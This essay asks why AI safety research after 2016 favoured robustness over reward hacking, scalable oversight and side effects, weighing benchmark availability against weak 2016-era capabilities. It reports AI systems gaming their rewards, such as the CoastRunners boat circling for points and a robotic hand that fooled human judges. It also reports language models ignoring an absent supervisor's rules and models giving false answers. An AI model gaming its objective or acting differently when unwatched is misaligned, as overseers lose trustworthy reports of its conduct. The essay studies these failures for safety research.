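# Weak 2016-era capabilities as an explanation for which AI safety problems were studied

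## The five problems of 2016 and which of them were taken up

Technical AI safety is research on how to find and prevent harmful behaviour that an AI system's designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a widely cited list of five problems in the field: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Over the following years, machine learning researchers wrote thousands of papers on robustness but far fewer on reward hacking, scalable oversight and side effects. Work on those three picked up after 2020.

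This pattern has two competing explanations. The benchmark explanation is that researchers took up the problems that had standard tests, clear scores and good prospects of publication. The capability explanation is that the AI systems of 2016 were too weak to show the other problems in a form worth studying. Both could be partly true. If the benchmark explanation is right, building a test for a neglected problem could revive work on it, but if the capability explanation is right, the test would probably help little until stronger systems arrived.

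### What AI systems could do in 2016

Machine learning means getting a computer to perform a task by adjusting it on data instead of writing out the rules. In supervised learning, the data are examples with the right answers attached, such as labeled photographs. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent isn't given the right answers. It takes actions over many steps, in a simulation or with real tools, and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function. In a video game it can be the score, but for a robot that cleans offices somebody has to invent it, and much of the trouble that Amodei and colleagues describe starts there.

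Two more terms matter mainly for the years after 2020. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and today's chatbots and coding agents are built on such models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward learned from people's judgements, usually their choices between two answers.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues cited recent advances in computer vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and the board game Go. Image classifiers could sort photographs into a thousand categories. Reinforcement learning agents had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. These were real achievements, but each system could do only the kind of task its builders had trained it to do. None could follow an arbitrary written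 request, write a useful program of any length, or carry out an errand on an ordinary computer.

### Five problems and one cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. Public discussion of such accidents had mostly concerned superintelligent machines. They thought these extreme cases led to needless speculation, and proposed discussing practical problems with the methods then in use.

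*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered problems "ready for experimentation today", while Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), called the same five "minor issues today". Both descriptions can be true, because a failure may do no harm in the products of its time and still appear in a small artificial case. The paper proposed starting with such cases: an agent that has to move a block through a room full of vases, a simulation in which the agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to earn high reward, and a pole-balancing task that reveals the reward in only one episode out of ten. The two explanations differ on how much anyone could learn from these cases with the agents of 2016.

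"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates all of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

In the first group of problems, the designer writes down the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. Side effects are harmful changes to the surroundings that the stated objective ignores. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase does not help much, because a real office contains more breakable things than anyone can list. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes may make new ones. A designer might also use a proxy reward, which is based on a measurable signal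 that differs from what the designer wants. For example, if successful cleaning normally goes along with the amount of bleach used, the designer might reward the robot for using bleach, and the robot might then pour it down the drain.

Scalable oversight forms a group by itself. The designer knows what good work is, or can ask somebody who does, but checking takes too much time and effort to do often. Amodei and colleagues imagine judging the robot by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones, and it has to learn the difference by occasionally asking the people who work there. Amodei and colleagues point out that relying on quick checks makes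 the problems in the first group worse, since these checks miss damage and cheating that a thorough inspection would catch.

In the last group of problems, the objective is right but the system still goes wrong because it has learned from too little data or poor data, or because its model is too crude. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent's trial and error from causing harm as it learns. The cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from, with distribution p₀, and the data it meets in use, with distribution p*. A system that is robust to this shift should often perform well on p* and should detect when it is performing badly. A robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that ruin an office, or try to wash a pet with soap,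 without signaling that it might be wrong.

### What existed before 2016

Some of the five problems had already been studied more than others by 2016. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five and cited two existing reviews instead of writing their own. Researchers had already developed methods that guard against the worst case instead of maximising the average, keep an agent among states from which it can recover, or learn from human demonstrations to reduce the need for exploration. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues could draw on anomaly detection, transfer learning and a family of tools from econometrics, and they wrote that a full review of this work would need a separate paper.

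"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" found mostly theoretical work on reward hacking, much of it about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. The observed cases came from scattered places. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Researchers of online advertising had studied feedback loops, as when a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them even more popular. For side effects, the precedent the paper cited was an informal discussion of "low impact agents". Its main proposal for scalable oversight drew heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors. The paper called its own ideas in these areas preliminary, and remarked in passing that simple agents and simple environments might explain why so few people had studied side effects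 and reward hacking.

Safe exploration and distributional shift already had research communities before anyone put them on a list of safety problems. A large literature on them after 2016 therefore does not by itself show that the list, or the benchmarks of the following years, attracted researchers.

### How much research each problem attracted

By far the largest count is for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a machine learning system fail, often through changes to an image that a person would not notice. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list that aimed to include every paper on the subject. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from the Waseda University research group that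 now continues the list.

Waseda University's continuation of the list had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a classifier trained on Carlini's list now selects the papers, and some recent entries are very different from work on doctored photographs. They cover tricking chatbots into breaking their safety rules, or planting poisoned documents for a language model to retrieve. Even so, the list grew by roughly 2,000 papers a year for nearly six years. Nobody has documented anything similar for reward hacking, scalable oversight or side effects.

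Adversarial examples are not one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues discuss them under reward hacking, because they can cause a learned reward function to score the wrong thing very highly. The topic also predates their paper. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) traces it to two publications from 2014 and 2015, the first of which showed a classifier confidently labelling a school bus as an ostrich. People who say that the field took up robustness are mostly describing work on adversarial examples, which is closely related to the fifth problem on the 2016 list but distinct from it.

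Toner and Acharya wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They started from a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by citations, looked for clusters in which safety keywords were common, and read titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant clusters. Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained. Three of these dealt with robustness and held 4,406, 967 and 781 papers, or 6,154 in total. The largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014 and began to grow rapidly around 2017.

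Another three clusters, with 2,252, 1,352 and 435 papers, dealt with reward learning, the study of how a system can learn what its objective should be, especially from people. This area comes nearest to the problem of wrong objectives and to scalable oversight. The clusters belong to robotics, however, so their total of 4,039 papers doesn't necessarily show that these safety problems received much attention. Their three most cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and a good part of the content concerns robots that imitate human demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought that much of the work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They judged 68% of the papers in the largest reward learning cluster relevant to safety, against 96% in the largest robustness cluster, and called the reward learning cluster's inclusion borderline. None of the eight clusters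 centred on reward hacking, although "wireheading" and "specification gaming" were among the search terms.

The 2016 paper appeared in a separate cluster on the future of AI, where it was the second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. This is surprising, because the paper was written to get away from speculation. It also suggests that many of the people who cited it were not running robustness experiments.

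Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) compared the topics more closely, for the years up to 2019, in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They searched three databases and found strong growth in research on adversarial robustness. They classed distributional shift and reward hacking as emerging topics, though reward hacking got less attention than other topics, and they described research into side effects as only beginning. Safe exploration was growing from a small base. So the two problems with the longest history also looked small beside adversarial examples, at least under the names that Amodei and colleagues had used for them.

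Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a search that closed in November 2023. They sorted the papers by the risks they address, with some papers under more than one heading. Noise and outliers came first with 110 papers. Unsafe exploration had 54, adversarial attacks 49 and changing data distributions 47. Undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that bypass their reward signals and agents that resist correction, came last with 20. "System misspecification" had 66 papers, but the influential ones that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list under it are about making a model forget part of its training data and retraining it quickly, not about reward hacking, as the heading might suggest. Adversarial attacks do not have the large lead in this review that Carlini's list would suggest, though robustness problems as a broader group do.

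Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provide a much larger sample for the most recent years. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Over the six years they counted 113 papers on scalable oversight and 127 on adversarial robustness. These counts are close largely because of how they classified the papers. They counted work on adversarial robustness as safety research only if it dealt with language models or agents, and put the robustness of image classifiers in another class. Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to provoke bad behaviour, had its own category, with 422 papers. Still, 113 papers at leading conferences is a real literature on a problem for which Amodei and colleagues had relied on an informal essay. The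 scheme has no separate categories for reward hacking and side effects.

### What the counts miss

All of these numbers depend on what counts as AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, almost eighty times the number that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. ETO explains that the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety and that researchers share no standard for what belongs in it.

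Silva and Oduro measured how much the choice matters by comparing their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which classified many of the same papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in their own safety class and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

This uncertainty is greater for some of the five problems than for others, because some have more names. Most people who study adversarial examples use that phrase, so Juric and colleagues could search for it by itself. Reward hacking has many names. Roytburg and Miller's keywords include reward hacking, specification gaming, objective misspecification and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people aim at it. Juric and colleagues searched for reward tampering, reward gaming and wireheading as well,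 but accepted a paper only if it also contained the term "AI". Even Amodei and colleagues used two names for scalable oversight, calling it "scalable supervision" in their abstract.

The search by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robustness met the condition just by naming its subject, while a paper on reward hacking had to use one of those words as well. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because too many areas of machine learning use the term, so their figures understate research on one of the five problems. They also did not search for "side effects", and they warned that some research on reward learning probably sits in clusters about reinforcement learning in general.

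Some work never reached a journal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included few preprints and no posts from LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers publish and argue. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work appeared only on blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on long-term safety problems, had decided not to publish most of its research.

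Correcting for all this might multiply the figure for reward hacking several times, but probably wouldn't bring it near a list of more than 13,000 papers. The order is therefore fairly secure for the years before 2020, though the size of the gap is uncertain. There is less evidence about side effects, since none of these researchers counted them separately. The evidence that they were neglected consists of the short survey by Amodei and colleagues, the remark by Juric and colleagues, and the lack of a side-effects category in the other sources.

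### The benchmark explanation

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, an essay drafted in 2022 by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, explains what makes a benchmark succeed. Hendrycks has created several benchmarks for robustness and for language models. The essay opens with "Metrics drive the ML field," and the two argue that anyone who wants researchers to work on a new problem has to give them a number to improve.

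Their conditions are demanding. Scoring should be automatic and objective, with a test set large enough to detect a 1% improvement, usually a few thousand examples. The result should be a single number with a clear floor and ceiling, so that an outsider can understand it at once. Researchers should be able to start without skills from several subfields or much training in the software. Existing systems should score low, because people assume that little remains to be done once scores reach 90%. Even so, the first paper should show a new method beating a simple baseline.

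Hendrycks and Woodside are especially wary of human judges. Judges cost money, and university researchers need an ethics board's approval to use them. They also see reliance on human judgement as a sign that nobody has yet worked out what good performance is. They think the conditions for a benchmark's success multiply rather than add, so a single defect can leave a benchmark unused. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so popular benchmarks tend to become more popular.

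Adversarial examples for image classifiers meet nearly all of these conditions. A researcher downloads a public set of labelled pictures and a public classifier, limits how much an attacker may change each picture, and reports the share of altered pictures that the classifier still gets right. An undefended classifier can score close to zero, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Each new defence also gives other researchers something to attack and write another paper about.

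The neglected problems are by nature harder to turn into benchmarks. Scalable oversight concerns work that takes too much time or effort to check, so researchers lack a quick automatic check. In reward hacking, the score itself goes wrong, and researchers need a second, better score that the agent does not train on to notice this. For side effects, someone must first decide which changes to the world count as harm. Benchmarks are still possible, because the designer can decide all these things in advance in a toy environment, a small simulated world built to show one problem in simple form. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a suite of such environments for safe exploration would serve as a benchmark. But benchmarks for the neglected problems take more work to design and give reviewers more to dispute.

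Some of the evidence on uptake fits this account. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and 1.1% on studies with people. Their sample begins in 2020, so it shows what safety researchers prefer to measure but cannot show that this preference caused the neglect in earlier years. Toner and Acharya hypothesized that the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn attention away from related problems, but left this for others to test. Familiarity may have mattered too. In a companion essay on open problems, Hendrycks observed that adversarial robustness was well known among machine learning researchers in general, while topics like honest AI were well known among safety researchers.

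Hendrycks and Woodside also give advice that fits less easily with an explanation based only on benchmarks. They tell designers to ask what has recently become possible, and to keep several ideas in reserve in case an advance suddenly makes one of them feasible. A benchmark is useful only if systems do badly on it but can still make some headway. If no system in 2016 could attempt a task in which reward hacking or costly oversight would matter, then the benchmark was missing because systems were weak.

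## The claim that 2016 systems were too weak, and what it predicts

The capability explanation comes from the 2016 paper itself. Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons to expect safety problems to grow: reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining direct control over more of the world. They also wrote that side effects are much more likely in a complex environment and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward "in a dangerous way", which they thought "may explain why these problems have received so little study".

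That claim is weaker than the capability explanation. It is about research before 2016, while the capability explanation is about the years after. It is hedged and has no evidence behind it. It is also consistent with simple agents hacking their rewards harmlessly, which some already did. The same paper mentions agents that exploited glitches to win video games.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aimed to list problems "ready for experimentation today." If the systems of 2016 were good enough for experiments, their weakness can't be the whole reason so few people ran them. But weakness could still have limited how far the research went, as the paper's plan for side effects shows. If agents learned to avoid the vases in a toy environment, Amodei and colleagues wanted to move on to real environments, where they expected the damage to be more varied. The agents of 2016 could attempt the toy task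 but could do very little in a real office, so a researcher could easily start on this problem and then be unable to take it further.

In Google's announcement, Olah described all five problems, including robustness to distributional shift, as minor for the present and as "long-term research questions." Since that description covers all five, it cannot by itself explain why researchers took up some and left the others.

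Dario Amodei returned to the subject in 2022, six years after the paper, when he was chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company he had founded in 2021 with six colleagues from OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he said that some models now had at least some of the properties that people worry about in future systems, and that this "maybe wasn't even true five years ago", which would be 2017, the year after the paper. His main example was large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. People can ask such a model about anything, nobody can be sure what it will answer, and it knows more than the person asking on some subjects. None of these properties is one of the five problems, but he thought they made current models useful for studying future ones.

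Jacob Steinhardt, another of the paper's six authors, made a more general argument the same year in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He used "emergence" for a change in kind that results from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for a sharp change of this sort. One of his examples is machine learning, which people had discussed since the 1950s but which became a dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. People can therefore know about an idea for decades before conditions make it worth pursuing.

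Both men spoke after language models had transformed the field, so hindsight may have influenced them. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since his company justifies building large models partly by the need to study their safety. The remark in the 2016 paper is better evidence in this respect, because it came before anyone knew which problems researchers would take up.

### Four meanings of "too weak"

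The claim that systems were too weak can mean four different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

"Too weak" can mean that the failure does not occur in weak systems at all. An image classifier only outputs a label, so it cannot knock over a vase. Other failures depend on an ability that appears at a certain size. Amodei explained in the Future of Life Institute interview that language models improve very steadily at predicting the next word as they grow, while particular skills can appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, but one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% of such sums right.

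His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave an example closer to safety. A small model that doesn't know an answer may ramble incoherently when someone repeats the question. Some larger models had, in her words, "figured out how to lie unintentionally", and a researcher had to rephrase the question to identify the falsehood. She did not think the models intended anything. Someone looking for this kind of falsehood in the small model would have found only incoherent answers. If a failure can be observed only above a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, a better test on a weaker system won't reveal it.

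"Too weak" can also mean that the failure occurs but is too trivial, or too easy to fix, to teach much. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop, which the company would catch in testing or replace after losing some revenue. They expected some readers to conclude that a bad objective reflects one designer's incompetence and is not a research topic. They answered that wrong objectives have general causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe. They added that these failures often go unnoticed inside larger systems and can take a lot of engineering to avoid. So they didn't accept that existing failures were trivial, even though they expected worse ones later.

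Alternatively, people may understand the problem, but the proposed remedy may need a capable model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that many safety methods "can only work on large models", and gives Constitutional AI and debate as examples. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In debate, models argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers cannot test these methods on a model that cannot follow a principle or sustain an argument.

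Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, described a misjudgement of this kind in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against the value of early work on RLHF was that much of the follow-up work succeeded only with models stronger than GPT-3, so people could have waited and spent the time on methods that suit smaller models.

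The last meaning of "too weak" is that a system's failures do no harm, so few people have a reason to care about them. A simulated robot that breaks a simulated vase harms nobody. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a system which only makes recommendations to a person can usually do only limited damage, while one that controls an industrial process may do damage that nobody can correct in time. But researchers can still learn from a harmless failure, so a lack of harm would explain a lack of money and urgency better than a lack of useful experiments.

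These meanings fit some of the neglected problems better than others. Absence of the failure is most plausible for side effects, because most systems in 2016 acted only in games and simulations, or did not act at all. It is least plausible for reward hacking, where the capability explanation has to rely on triviality. The need for a capable remedy applies mainly to scalable oversight. Harmlessness is the weakest of the four as an explanation of the whole pattern, because researchers wrote thousands of papers about adversarial examples, which were also harmless in the laboratory.

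### The argument and its weak points

Written out in steps, the argument for the capability explanation runs as follows:

1. Machine learning researchers mostly study failures that they can observe in working systems.
2. The systems of 2016 and the next few years did not show reward hacking, side effects or the difficulties of oversight in a form that experiments could learn much from.
3. Language models and agents after 2020 did.
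4. Research on these problems grew once such systems existed.
5. So the weakness of the earlier systems explains most of the earlier neglect.

The opening premise does not apply to theory, because a mathematician can prove that a certain kind of agent would tamper with its reward without having to build one. Most early work on reward hacking was theoretical, which is why Amodei and colleagues called for experiments that would produce the problem and test solutions. Weak systems therefore cannot explain why there was so little theory, but they could explain the shortage of ordinary machine learning papers if most of the field runs experiments.

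*A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, an essay on how machine learning research works, supports that assumption. It describes most of the field as empirical and argues that empirical research advances through well-defined metrics. People usually cite this in favour of the benchmark explanation, but the capability explanation depends on it just as much, because theorists would not have had to wait for better systems. The essay also lists an empirical definition, the right incentives, and tractability as conditions for progress on a goal. Tractability depends partly on what current systems can do, so capability plays a role even in this version of the benchmark explanation.

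A larger problem is that "not meaningful to study" doesn't imply "not studied". Even if nobody could have learned much about reward hacking from the agents of 2017, researchers might still have studied it, since people often spend years on work that turns out to teach them little. The argument works only if researchers judged at the time that the work would be pointless and stayed away for that reason. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) took the opposite view. Many other researchers had probably never considered the question, in which case they didn't work on the problem because they hadn't heard of it or weren't interested in it.

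Some people did reason in the way the argument requires. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a forum post from 2022, was written by a former AI strategy researcher who gave up the subject because it seemed too early, since every conclusion depended on what advanced AI would look like and nobody knew. The post argues that better systems make better safety research possible, and cites Redwood Research, a safety group whose experiments on language models could not have been done before such models existed. One commenter accepts that some important work has to wait for systems closer to human-level AI, but argues that useful work can also be done earlier, and that safety researchers who do what they can now will end up further ahead than if they had paused until then.

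Both sides accept that some useful work has to wait, though they disagree about how much, and this is enough for the capability explanation to be partly right. However, one person's reason for leaving strategy research is weak evidence about why thousands of machine learning researchers never worked on side effects.

The timing of the growth in research after 2020 doesn't show that stronger systems caused it. Language models also brought money, commercial products, new benchmarks and many new researchers into the field, and any of these changes could have contributed. Even if stronger systems were necessary, they may have removed only one of several obstacles.

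The argument must also assume that the weak systems of 2016 showed robustness failures in a form worth studying, or it can't explain why robustness research did well in the same years. Image classifiers clearly did show such failures, but they also had excellent benchmarks, so the success of research on adversarial examples fits both explanations equally well.

### What each explanation predicts

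A better comparison sorts problems at a given date into four cases, by whether each has a good benchmark and whether the systems of the day are capable enough to show it in a useful form.

| Case | Benchmark explanation predicts | Capability explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Good benchmark, weak systems | Many papers soon after the benchmark appears | Few papers until stronger systems arrive, then growth, perhaps on the old benchmark |
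| Capable systems, no benchmark | Scattered reports, and little sustained research until somebody publishes a standard test | Growth anyway, through case reports and improvised tests, with benchmarks following later |
| Good benchmark, capable systems | Growth | Growth |
| No benchmark, weak systems | Neglect, apart from theory | Neglect, apart from theory |

The two explanations make different predictions only when a problem has a benchmark or capable systems, but not both. Much of the revival took place after both had arrived, so it can help decide between the explanations only if somebody works out which came first. Suppose capable systems appeared in one year and a standard benchmark two years later. A rise in papers during those two years would favour the capability explanation, while a rise only after the benchmark appeared would favour the benchmark explanation.

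The same cases can test two explanations that combine benchmarks and capable systems. If research needs both, it should stay small whenever either is missing. If either one is enough, research should grow even when only one is present. A single example of a good benchmark that nobody used while systems were weak would show that benchmarks are not sufficient, but not that they are unnecessary.

AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, may be an example of a benchmark without capable systems. In some of the environments, the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wants, so a gap between the two can reveal reward hacking. The environments were public and gave automatic scores. The two explanations differ on whether the agents of 2017 were too weak to make the environments informative.

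In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the old grid environments to text and tested four newer language models on them, without training the models on the tasks or describing the goal. One environment has a short route through a hazardous area and a supervisor who is sometimes absent. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 28.09 but a hidden score of 13.39. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

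This is what the capability explanation predicts for an old benchmark once stronger systems arrive, although one paper doesn't amount to growth in uptake. Some of the results also complicate the idea that stronger systems show more of the failure. In an environment where a boat should complete laps, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model had a hidden score of −9.06. Its score rose to 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao added an instruction to complete laps, so the missing instruction was part of the problem. Another version, which reasons at length before each move, scored 48.42 without that instruction. The model that was better at working out the task also behaved more as the designer wanted. The capability explanation can allow for this if stronger systems fail in more instructive ways rather than more often, but that is harder to measure.

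Çağatan and Zhao also describe a situation in which capable systems exist but benchmarks do not. They write that most recent cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Outsiders can't practically retrain these models because they are expensive and private. Researchers had still published papers on such cases, as the capability explanation predicts, but Çağatan and Zhao found no controlled setting in which to reproduce the failure and test remedies. Capable systems may therefore be enough for people to discover and describe a failure, while steady work on fixing it also needs a standard test. A count that combines papers describing failures with papers on fixing them would hide this difference.

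*Race to the Top: Benchmarks for AI Safety* argues that good safety benchmarks will not necessarily appear quickly by default, and gives several reasons to expect too few of them. If so, for some known problems, researchers will probably have capable systems for years before they have an agreed way to measure progress. Such gaps could last long enough for researchers to compare the two predictions.

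### What would count against each explanation

The benchmark explanation would be weaker if a free, well-designed and easy test for a neglected problem had gone almost unused for years, or if research on a problem had grown rapidly without any standard test. The capability explanation would be weaker if researchers had produced a large and productive literature on side effects or reward hacking using only weak systems, or if capable systems had openly shown one of these failures for a long time and hardly anyone had studied it until a benchmark appeared.

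The evidence needed to refute the claim that 2016 systems were too weak depends on what "too weak" means. If it means that reward hacking did not occur in weak systems, a single agent exploiting a glitch in 2016 refutes it. If it means that such cases were too trivial, refuting it requires a lesson from a weak system that still held for a strong one. If it means that remedies could not be usefully tested on weak systems, it fails if an oversight method gave informative results on small models.

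Defenders of either explanation can avoid refutation if they are free to redefine terms. Hendrycks and Woodside, in their Center for AI Safety essay on metrics, set so many conditions for a successful benchmark that a defender of the benchmark explanation can find fault with almost any unused test. If popularity counts as a sign of quality, the explanation becomes circular, because it infers a benchmark's quality from the same popularity that quality is meant to explain.

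The phrase "meaningful study" is just as flexible. A defender of the capability explanation can dismiss any research on weak systems as not meaningful, and can explain away any neglect of a problem in strong systems by saying the systems were not yet strong enough. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems". That is a reasonable claim about the future, but a threshold is useful for explaining the past only if someone specifies where it lay and when systems crossed it.

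Researchers could guard against this by fixing the definitions before looking at paper counts. They could have judges rate each benchmark against Hendrycks and Woodside's list without knowing how widely it was used. They could call a study of a weak system meaningful if its main finding later held in stronger systems. And they could measure capability by performance on ordinary tasks, because a measure based on the failure itself would make the reasoning circular.

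Even with these precautions, the effect of benchmarks would be hard to separate from the effect of capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) reports that scores on popular machine learning benchmarks are highly correlated with model scale, which suggests that most of these benchmarks measure much the same general ability. A new test named after a safety problem may still mostly measure how capable the models are. If more papers on the problem then appear, either the test or the stronger models may have attracted the researchers.

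## Reward hacking in weak and strong systems

Reward hacking is the hardest case for the capability explanation, because systems far weaker than those of 2016 had already done it, including one made of ten transistors.

### A radio, a boat and a hand

The evolved radio that Amodei and colleagues cited came out of an attempt to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the experiment. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many random designs and varies them, tried out each circuit on real hardware. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to reward the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles a second, the score was

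a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two milliseconds, and k a constant. Below 60 cycles the score was just a.

Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. An amplifier gets a high value of a, and the radio signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. This reward hack led to a publication in another field, because Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve. They did not treat the radio as a failure, and presented it as only the second device whose sensors had arisen in a way comparable to natural evolution.

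The best-known case appeared six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score reflected racing when it added the game to an internal benchmark. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent raced better than people do.

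Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) later attributed the boat's behavior to an error in reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe if each situation has a fixed value and the agent's small reward for moving between situations is the change in value. An agent that returns to where it started therefore gains nothing overall. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every circle, so circling became the best strategy.

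In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used RLHF to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the hand learned only to appear to grasp it. In this case the weak point was the human judges, who approved movements that looked like a grasp.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists more cases of this kind, such as a Pong player from the same 2017 work that kept the ball going back and forth instead of winning the point, and Atari agents from 2018 that scored high on a learned reward but low in the actual game. In hide-and-seek from 2020, the hiding agents learned to leave the play area and run away forever.

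### Bugs to fix or a subject to study

Amodei and colleagues answered the objection that such failures were nothing new. They wrote that in the simple systems of the time, reward hacking might not occur, or developers could correct it "without too much harm" as they went along. The CoastRunners boat fits this reply. It hurt nobody, a person watching the game could see at once what was wrong, and a different scoring rule would probably have fixed the problem.

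People who ran into reward hacking often treated it as a nuisance. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected and fact-checked stories of evolutionary algorithms that subverted their designers' intentions or exposed bugs in their code. Many researchers in the field had such stories but knew of no earlier collection. The stories rarely suited a scientific paper, as Lehman and colleagues explain: "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused". A bug report revealed that a robotic arm from 2018, trained to slide a block to a target on a table, moved the table instead.

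These habits can support either side. If researchers fixed each case in an afternoon and learned nothing, the failures were trivial, as the capability explanation requires. But leaving failures out of papers would also hide cases that others could have learned from. The collection by Lehman and colleagues shows at least that such failures were plentiful and easy to find.

The early cases also fit the general causes of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed. The boat is an example of Goodhart's law, and the hand's judges could only imperfectly see whether it had met its goal. Amodei and colleagues also warned that an agent that finds an easy source of reward will not be inclined to stop, which matters more the longer the agent runs.

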